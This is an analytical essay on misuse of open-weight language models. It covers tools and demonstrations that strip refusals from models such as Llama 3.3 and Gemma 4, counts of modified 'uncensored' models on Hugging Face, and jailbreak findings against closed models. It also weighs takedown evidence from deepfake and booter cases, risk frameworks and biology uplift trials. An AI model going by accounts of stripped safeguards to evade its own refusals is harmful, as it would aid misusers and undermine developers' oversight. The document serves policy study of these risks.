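Both versions apply to open-weight models. People can share a modified model as a file, as they do songs, and a method of removing refusals can work on one model after another. The maker of a tool that automates the job told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to the newspaper's report, which The Irish Times carried in May 2026 as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Model developers are also in a weaker position than film studios,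 which try to keep their files scarce. The developer of an open-weight model has already given everyone the file, so a misuser only has to break its refusals.

However, Biddle and colleagues thought that protection could sometimes work. Even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared copies only within small, isolated groups, although even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached every interested user instantly. They thought the interesting cases lay between these extremes, and that it would be useful to measure how fast copies spread.

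"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" lists five things a sharing network needs: a way to put new files in, a way to carry them to users, devices that can play them, a search mechanism and storage. Legal action had done the most damage to search. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, left songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them. After legal action forced it to block searches for certain artists and then to police everything shared through it, it offered fewer songs and lost users. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its computers supplied most of the files, so lawyers could target those few.

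A modified model is a ready-made substitute for a blocked misuser only if they can find a copy, trust it and run it.

### How many modified models there are

Several groups have counted modified language models on Hugging Face, using different methods and reaching different totals. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gave a figure for models modified by one particular method. The MIT researcher Stephen Casper gave a rough figure in a 2025 talk (in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, used software to identify modified models. The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the US security company 10a Labs.

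| Who counted | Period | How | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed on the hub for one removal method | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
| Casper | 2025 | Searched the hub for two words that such models use in their names | Some 7,000 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | Software sorted over 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keyword searches, then an AI classifier sorted 17,727 pages | 12,360 pages, including 3,471 original models |

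The totals differ partly because one model can appear on several pages. Of the pages that 10a Labs found, 8,164 held compressed copies of other people's modified models, in formats suited to ordinary computers, or about 2.4 copies for each original. The rest were training datasets and blends of several models. If the other counts also include copies, the number of distinct modified models is well below their totals.

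None of the counts is exact. A keyword search misses models with discreet names, and 10a Labs did not check its classifier's decisions by hand. Its count also leaves out other hubs and private sharing. But all four counts are in the thousands. The supply is also growing quickly. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before one automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

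Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the modified model then answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper did not report whether the answers were correct, so the test is better evidence of how easily someone can remove refusals than of how much the modified model would help a misuser.

The toolmaker also claimed that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and he has an interest in his tool looking popular, but it is not implausible. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found an average of 15,461 downloads per modified model, and a total of about 179 million. The average is a poor guide to a typical model, because the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million.

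Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, explains that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models. The totals can miss users too, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. The 13 million downloads show that modified models are easy to get, but they could represent a few hundred thousand people or several million.

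### How easy it is to find a copy

Someone who knows that modified models exist can find one on Hugging Face with a single search. The hub does little to prevent this. Its label for pages that are not suitable for all audiences does not stop downloads, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the modified models carried it.

The hub could do more, because the supply of copies is concentrated, much as it was on Gnutella. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original modified models, 61% of which had published only one. But three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. Closing those three would affect far more copies than closing any three of the original producers. It would also affect ordinary users, since modified models made up only 6% of one of the three accounts' output.

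Deleting an original achieves much less, because copies stay up under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites. 10a Labs gives the example of one of the three large accounts, which had published 936 copies and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. It says the models are still available elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

The toolmaker told NPR that he was working to keep his software available in case hubs took modified models down. GitHub, which hosts the software, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but not source code that someone could use to develop such attacks, because that code has educational value.

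A misuser may not need to search for a substitute. NPR described a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get round a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another user recommended the automated tool. Biddle and colleagues expected this kind of sharing to survive within social groups even if the authorities closed every public index. A pupil without such a group has to know what to look for.

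### Whether people can trust and run it

A modified model usually comes from a stranger, and the file may contain something other than the model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes malicious code found in May 2026 on a Hugging Face page that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. Anyone who followed the page's instructions on a Windows computer installed a program that stole data. The page was among the most popular on the site and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

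That page did not offer a modified model, so the danger is general. It is probably worse for people who want modified models, because no well-known company publishes an official version to compare them with. But the danger only deters people who know about it, and the page's popularity suggests that plenty of users do not check, even if bots made many of the 200,000 downloads.

People who do check can look for an account with a track record. The largest repackager has been active since January 2024, describes itself as a team, and takes requests from users in about 3,000 public discussions. If Hugging Face closed that account, someone else could upload the same files within days, but cautious users would have less reason to trust an account without that history. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the fear of malware puts off.

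Small models have become easy to run. About 41% of the pages that 10a Labs found held models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on laptops and ordinary graphics cards. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough to use an automated tool. Larger models need more memory, and few home computers have a graphics processor that could hold even the compressed version of the larger Apertus. A blocked misuser who wants abusive messages can probably make do with a small model, but one who relied on a leading closed model for difficult technical work would get a much weaker tool.

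A modified copy may also do less than its name suggests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study of 8,608 modified models, which found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The best evidence that convenience matters comes from 10a Labs' survey of GitHub, which found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. 10a Labs classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. That growth began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of models. 10a Labs links it to a model library that lets a developer install a model with one command. About 43% of the applications mentioned this library in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, which the library offers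 by default, powered 30% of the applications.

These developers could write software and could easily have downloaded a file, yet most seem to have used whatever was most convenient. This supports the second view, because it suggests that a little extra effort affects even skilled people's choices. However, 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, whose numbers may have risen just as fast during 2025.

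Some people offer modified models as a service, so users don't have to install anything. Of the 1,643 applications, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging app where users can chat with bots. One commercial AI service commissioned its own modified model and sells access to it. These services make a substitute very easy to use, but they also bring back an intermediary that can refuse.

### After fake-nude sites lost their suppliers

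Nobody appears to have measured what blocked users of a language model do next. The closest measurements concern sexual fakes of real people.

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sharing deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of someone without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated them as one and studied what happened on three other sites.

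For each site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography that had moved in step with the fakes section before the events. They used it to estimate what would have happened to the fakes section without those events. To see whether a gap between the estimate and the actual outcome could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections and checked whether any of them diverged as much.

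Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the fakes section of one site, called Website A in the study, had 737 more posts a week than its control and 111 more newly active contributors. On Website B, the section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts a week, but the sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests had about 3,294 more posts a week, but that comparison is weaker, partly because 4chan had been offline for eleven days just before the vote and there were only ten boards to compare. In a sample of 1,000 threads from the adult requests board, 86% opened with a request for a sexual fake.

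Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites and did not reduce it. Their data rule out an obvious fall on the sites they studied, but it is doubtful that displaced users caused the rise. The increase on Website A began in mid-March, before either event. It also looks too large. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, an average of about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier towards the end, but its former users could hardly account for all the growth.

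Improvements in AI image tools during 2025 may better explain some of the rise. They would increase posts in the sections for AI fakes but do little to increase posts in those for ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control would not remove their effect. Some of the 4chan posts may also have yielded no image or tool, since hardly any of the requests that Medeiros and colleagues studied there got either in reply.

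The study also does not measure how many people gave up, because someone who stops posting leaves no trace on another site. Closing MrDeepFakes removed a place to share and commission fakes, but people still had the means to make them. The study is better evidence about communities that already swap such images than about a pupil who tries an app once.

Civitai's ban on models of real people, also in May 2025, did remove the models themselves. The company cited new legislation as well as pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Before the ban, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804, about 15%, were flagged as depicting real people. Researchers later counted at least 50,000 deletions, 404 Media reported, compared with about 5,000 models that reappeared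 on Hugging Face.

On those figures, at most about one deleted model in ten turned up again. More may have survived, because the reporter searched only one hub and could find only files that matched the researchers' list. Users also kept copies on their own machines. People can also make new models, since *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that doing so now takes little time, computing power or expertise.

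The models that did reappear were much harder to find. Their uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity returned nothing. A visitor had to know about a separate website, built by the archivists, that matched the old Civitai pages to the new copies. Hundreds of people in the archivists' chat group knew where it was, but a newcomer probably did not.

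In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the company had removed some of the tools that journalists found in 2025, but that many others remained. Most of the users it had identified still had accounts, and one user hosted more than a dozen tools aimed at political figures.

Nobody counted the images people made before and after Civitai's ban, so the case gives no value for *d*. The case may also make removal look more effective than it would be for language models. Each banned model imitates one person, so someone who wants a particular woman's likeness needs the model that imitates her. A modified language model serves everyone who has it, so if nine in ten copies disappeared, the rest could still meet the whole demand, provided people could find them.

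### After police closed attack-for-hire sites

Police operations against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, provide a clearer before-and-after measurement. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection or website with traffic until it stops working. A month's access typically cost $10 to $20, and buyers needed no technical skill. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied whether arrests and closures reduced the number of attacks.

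They used two sets of data. One came from decoy machines that attackers had mistaken for useful relays, and covered five years from 2014. The other was the running total of attacks that the booters displayed on their own sites, which the researchers collected weekly from November 2017. They compared the number of attacks each week with the number a statistical model predicted from the usual trend and seasonal pattern.

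Court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Attacks fell significantly but briefly after a single booter closed. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut its section for booters, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 web addresses, which immediately took seven services offline. Attacks then fell by a third for at least ten weeks.

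Some displacement did occur. A new forum for booters opened a few months after HackForums closed its section, and had almost 800 members when it shut in April 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a second study of a takedown, found that one booter quickly resumed business at a new web address. But customers did not all switch at once, even though other cheap booters were still available. The estimated size of the FBI effect depends on how the researchers modelled seasonal variation, because attacks usually rise around Christmas, which is why the FBI chose that week.

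An undressing app or a Telegram bot is like a booter in that somebody has to keep it running, advertise it and collect the money. In the slides for their paper, Collier and colleagues suggest concentrating on the server managers, whose work is tedious and low-status. A modified model on a laptop has no such staff. The booter results therefore suggest that closing hosted services could reduce misuse for a few months at a time, but they don't support the same conclusion about deleting files from a hub.

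Police have repeated these operations since. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a later international campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post about the work on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge researchers write that if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and became niche services for committed criminals, "that alone would be a win". Supporters of the second view hope for something similar from hub and hosting rules.

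Members of a group can move much faster than booter customers did. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) followed the users of Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, after internet companies cut it off. They quickly moved to the forum's Telegram channels and went back as soon as the forum returned. They did not shift to a rival forum in significant numbers. The group stayed together, as Civitai's archivists did. A closure that scatters individual customers may leave such a group almost intact.

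### Offenders offline often give up

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because critics of crime prevention have long argued that a burglar who finds one door locked will try the next. In the best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers collected 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by changing the layout of a place or adding security. They looked for signs that offenders had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of crime.

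*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the 102 evaluations checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they found the opposite effect, in which crime also fell in places or categories that the project had not targeted. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the movement of crime to nearby places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

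The 26% is the share of checks that found some evidence of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it does not estimate *d*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. The comparison in the 13 studies is more useful because it implies that *d* was usually below one. Offenders may have moved to places or crimes that the studies did not cover, such as internet fraud, so the review could undercount displacement. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) also found that displacement was "far from inevitable" in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a later review of police operations in small areas.

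The reasons why offenders give up apply to AI better than the percentages do. The police guide says opportunists are more likely to stop than career criminals, and offenders prefer places and methods they know. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant one. Teenagers who lose the one shop that sold them alcohol may not know which other shop would, and most shops would refuse them.

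Distance matters much less online, where the next supplier may be one search away. The share of suppliers that refuse still matters, and it differs between kinds of misuse. Most of the leading image editors on Hugging Face ran on models that would undress people, so someone turned away by one could probably find another that would comply. The best-known chatbots refuse many harmful requests, and a casual user who gets a refusal may never have heard of modified models.

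That could change quickly as more people learn about modified models and apps make them easier to use. Researchers could also measure it. When the account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, some of those files would have existed under other accounts and some would not. Researchers could count the remaining copies of each file and check whether the GitHub projects that depended on the missing files switched to another source, stopped working or closed.

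## How the answer changes with an attacker's skill and resources

When an account with hundreds of modified models disappears from a hub, a pupil following a link to one of them may be stuck. A programmer will probably find another copy the same evening, and an army laboratory that saved the file months ago won't be affected. The static-defender claim holds for all of them, because the developer of the original model can't change or recall any copy they have. But people draw three conclusions from that claim, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

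### Three conclusions from one claim

Some people conclude only that some attacker will get through, which a single success is enough to prove. Financial Times reporters provided one when they stripped the refusals from Llama 3.3 in minutes. Casper and colleagues take it for granted that some attacker will succeed and ask how much work developers can make attackers do. A single success is alarming if it can do enormous damage or if the attacker can share the result with everyone else.

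A newsroom demonstration can't show that most misusers will get through, though others conclude that they will. Showing it would take a count of how many blocked people got what they wanted anyway, and for language models there is only expert judgement. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a model from hubs as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", although motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. It does not estimate how many casual users the barrier affects.

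A third group concludes that publishing the weights gives a determined adversary something it lacked. Supporting that conclusion requires comparing what the adversary can do with the weights with what it could have done without them, using closed models, older open-weight models and its own experts. Removing a model's refusals shows only that the adversary can get the model's answers. If the adversary could have got equally good answers elsewhere, the developer's inability to respond made no difference to it.

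Whether some attackers can evade a rule, how much the model helps them, and whether the rule stops less determined people are separate questions. Chinese military researchers ignored Meta's licence without difficulty, but Llama gave them little advantage if a Chinese model would have served them as well. Neither point helps predict whether a teenager gives up when a website refuses a request.

### Measuring what a release adds

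The best-known method for comparing the world with and without a release comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the group were academics, but it also included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or distribute open models. They measure the marginal risk of intentional misuse against closed models and older technology, such as web search. Their method has six steps:

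1. Name the threat, how someone would carry it out, who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Ask how easily new or adapted defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Skipping the early steps can make a finding sound worse than it is. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that produces accurate information about pandemic-capable viruses when the same information is already on the internet. The attacker's resources matter too. Sophisticated hackers have long used automated tools to find flaws in software, so a model that finds flaws may help them less than it helps someone who never learned to use those tools.

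Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six were incomplete. They stressed that the omissions left those studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not make them wrong. They then worked through two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. They rated the second risk low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had managed this with open models, and because defenders could use the same tools.

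In the second judgement, from February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, so anyone who wants to rely on that judgement now would have to redo the last three steps.

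They also admitted that the method cannot show whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh benefits against risks. It does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, or make developers, hubs and social networks act together.

A different objection is that small increases in risk compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new open-weight model raises the risk by 3% over what the previous one left behind. After 20 releases, the risk is 81% higher than at the start, since 1.03²⁰ is about 1.81. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk and then compare every addition with it.

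The order of releases also affects who appears responsible. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call that baseline "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability. Because gpt-oss was already public, those models added less to what was available than they would have a month earlier.

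This objection is mainly about the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones such as the same model offered only through its developer's service. A developer could also measure against a fixed date, and the additions would then show up in the total. Somebody would still have to choose the date and the acceptable total, and no authority can impose either on developers in both the United States and China.

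The framework by Tse and colleagues partly repeats the problem. They recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are better than the leading closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them, so a model with a given ability to help attackers needs less checking each time the closed models improve. Their separate advice to judge a release by the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could extract avoids this, because it doesn't depend on what competitors have published. They also accept that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm the model might lead to later.

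People can make the same mistake when judging measures taken after release. If one of ten hosts starts refusing while the others serve anyone, its refusal prevents almost nothing, but refusals by all ten might stop most casual misusers.

### Saying who the attacker is

Developers need to specify which attacker they mean before they can estimate how much a model adds to that attacker's abilities. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. He looked at two kinds of misuse, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

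The developer Magic was unusually specific about cyberattacks, imagining a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Other developers wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and four of the twelve described no attacker for either kind of misuse. Makers of major open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control after release. Z.AI has since helped to write the framework with four tiers of user.

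Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. More money and time allow more attempts, which can change a test result even if the model stays the same. In an invented example, a model produces a working attack in 2% of attempts. An attacker who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 100 has about an 87% chance, assuming that attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked. A developer who tests five attempts and reports a low success rate has described only the danger from an attacker with little money or time.

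### Novices who keep trying

The best evidence about unskilled people comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools.

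The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The work took place in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

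Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

The group without AI can also represent novices whom a host or filter has turned away and who have found no substitute. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, turning them all away would prevent about 30% of their successes on a typical task, with an interval from zero to about 62%. The share would be smaller if some novices found a modified model.

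There are good reasons not to be reassured by the trial. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and tested the steps separately, so it can't show whether anyone could have set up a laboratory and completed a whole project. Some participants may have got less from the models than they could have. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

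The participants were paid by the hour, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 sessions over the eight weeks. The trial is therefore better evidence about people who start with no skill and persist than about casual misusers who give up at the first refusal.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on paper. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. Those models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which Hong's participants also used. The difference between the trials is therefore more likely to come from the tasks than the models, since a model can write down a procedure, but text alone can't teach someone to notice that cells are dying.

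Both trials used closed models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers. Anyone can now download a similar or better model. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

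### Skilled people who avoid extra work

A skilled individual can do much more alone. Zhang reports that RAND, a US research institute, described a similar attacker in a study of how people might steal model weights. This was one person who was good at information security and had a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Such a person could remove a small model's refusals without help, but would probably have to rent machines for the largest models and so would again need a company's services.

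An attacker's ability to exploit a flaw is a poor guide to whether they will. Much of computer security rests on the assumption that an attacker may exploit any flaw that exists. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that writing a working attack takes a lot of initial work, which leads attackers to put it off. Their mathematical model predicts that people who attack large numbers of computers will mostly use one flaw in each version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to develop attacks on new flaws. In the paper, a large set of recorded attacks supported all three predictions.

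*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) applied an earlier version of the theory to records of attacks on more than a million computers, supplied by the security company Symantec. An attack method lasted about two years before another replaced it. How often new methods appeared depended on how quickly people updated their software, rather than on how long attackers had known about a flaw. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports that the top 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks across most types of software.

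If people who misuse AI behave in the same way, they will stop working against a fixed defence as soon as something works. One public method for removing refusals is enough until the model changes. A hosted provider that revises its filters each month can make attackers repeat the initial work each month, whereas a companion classifier that comes with the weights makes them do it at most once. Being able to respond therefore helps a defender even when every response eventually fails.

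The theory also implies that ready-made tools matter more than the best attacker's skill. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) distinguishes commodified attacks, which are already available to the attacker, from tailored ones, which need some engineering. A modified model on a hub is commodified in this sense, and hub rules can at least affect how easily people find it.

These studies are a limited guide to AI because they concern software flaws and their data predate the current models. A model that writes attack code easily would reduce the effort that makes attackers delay. Symantec's records include only the attacks its products recognised. Allodi and Massacci exclude attackers who pick a particular victim, such as industrial spies, because their motives are unpredictable and there is little data to test a theory about them.

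Organised criminals fall between these cases, and can also sell a finished tool to people who could not have made it. Evidence about what such groups do with open-weight models is scarce and skewed. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. But a company can study only the accounts on its own service, so its reports will tend to show criminals who depend on a host and will miss groups that run downloaded models on their own machines.

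Criminals can exploit closed models too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But vendors can block the jailbreaks they learn of, and SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. For a group that wants to avoid extra work, the main attraction of an open-weight model may be that a method that works once will keep working.

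### States that use other people's services

Of all attackers, states have the most alternatives to any one open-weight model. A state can train its own model, hire experts, or try to steal a closed model. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights. Releasing a model's weights should therefore help a rich state less than it helps a small group with similar intentions and no laboratory.

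Less wealthy governments may still gain something. Zhang notes that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still monitor how that model was used because it was closed, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could not do the same.

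States also use commercial services when they don't have to. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, and Google both reported on malware, tied to a Russian group, that called an open-weight model through a hosted service. The group could presumably have run the model on its own server. Because it used a hosted service instead, a determined adversary depended on a host's policy.

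The host could have closed the account behind the malware, and copies already on victims' computers might then have stopped receiving instructions. The group would have had to open another account or set up a server, and perhaps infect some machines again, which would have delayed it but not stopped it. The host would also have had to notice the malware, whose requests to a model can look like a programmer's ordinary questions. A host that looks only at single requests could easily miss them.

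This case suggests that determined adversaries sometimes use an intermediary even when they could do without one. One case can't show how common this is, and AI companies would find less evidence of malware that relies on a group's own server.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Determined adversaries gain from a release only if it offers something they could not already get. OpenAI tested this in 2025, before it published gpt-oss, by fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models.

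Zhang's summary of the same study is more worrying. He writes that OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. The test results he reports help to reconcile the two summaries. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same as gpt-oss. A release can add real risk, but only a little, when similar models are already available. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and its result reflects the alternatives available in August 2025.

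*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on the institute's own hacking tests. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

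The effect of the lag depends on whether an attacker could get past the safeguards on a closed model when it first came out. Attackers who could have already had that level of help for months. The open-weight release gives them lower costs, more privacy and a model that nobody can withdraw, but no new ability. Attackers whom the safeguards stopped get the ability when the open-weight model arrives, so the closed models' refusals delayed them by about half a year. Defenders can use that time, but according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that they now have less of it to prepare for new kinds of attack.

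A single figure for the lag can hide large differences between tasks. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. It helped to develop attacks without refusing. An attacker looking for the hardest flaws therefore still has a reason to use closed models, whose vendors can monitor use and respond. Open models may already be enough for an attacker with simpler needs.

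### An example with invented numbers

Made-up figures can show how differences between attackers affect total harm. Suppose a published model attracts 10,000 casual misusers, 300 skilled individuals and three determined groups, which could be criminal or state-run. Licences, gates, hosting policies and filters cut the casual misusers' success rate from 60% to 20%. They barely affect the skilled individuals and don't affect the determined groups. One unit of harm is the harm from one casual success.

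| Attackers | Number | Harm per success | Success without levers | Success with levers | Expected harm without levers | Expected harm with levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 10,000 | 1 | 60% | 20% | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Skilled individuals | 300 | 10 | 80% | 75% | 2,400 | 2,250 |
| Determined groups | 3 | 5,000 | 90% | 90% | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Total | 10,303 | | | | 21,900 | 17,750 |

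The number of successful incidents falls by 64%, from about 6,243 to about 2,228. Harm falls by only 19%, because the three groups cause most of it. In this model, the 64% fall supports the view that small obstacles stop most misuse, and the 13,500 units in the last column support the view that the rules miss the dangerous people.

If each determined success did 50 units of harm instead of 5,000, the levers would still prevent 4,150 units, but that would now be 49% of the total harm. Fake reviews or harassment might fit this case, since a well-funded group can produce more of them than one person can but can't make them catastrophic.

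Shared copies matter just as much. Suppose modified models become so easy to find and use that casual misusers succeed 55% of the time despite the levers. If each success by a determined misuser again causes 5,000 units of harm, the levers would reduce total harm by just 3%. They would still work as designed, and every host might refuse as many requests as before.

These figures don't measure how much harm the release itself caused. That also depends on how often the determined groups would have succeeded if nobody had published the weights. If that rate is 85%, they would have done 12,750 units of harm anyway, so the release accounts for 750 of their 13,500 units. If it is 20%, the release accounts for 10,500. The levers make no difference to these groups in either case, but the case against publishing is much stronger at the lower rate.

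Chance also makes the levers hard to judge from experience. If each group has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed about 73% of the time and exactly two about 24% of the time. When one group fails by chance, harm falls by 5,000 units, which is more than all the levers combined prevent. A government that compared total harm before and after a new hub rule could easily credit the rule with an unrelated failure, or dismiss a useful rule because one more group happened to succeed.

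Almost every input is unknown. Nobody has counted the misusers at each level. The biology trial's completion rates of 5% to 7% are for one difficult project and are weak evidence about easier kinds of misuse. The fall in casual success and the rebound from shared copies both depend on what people do after a refusal.

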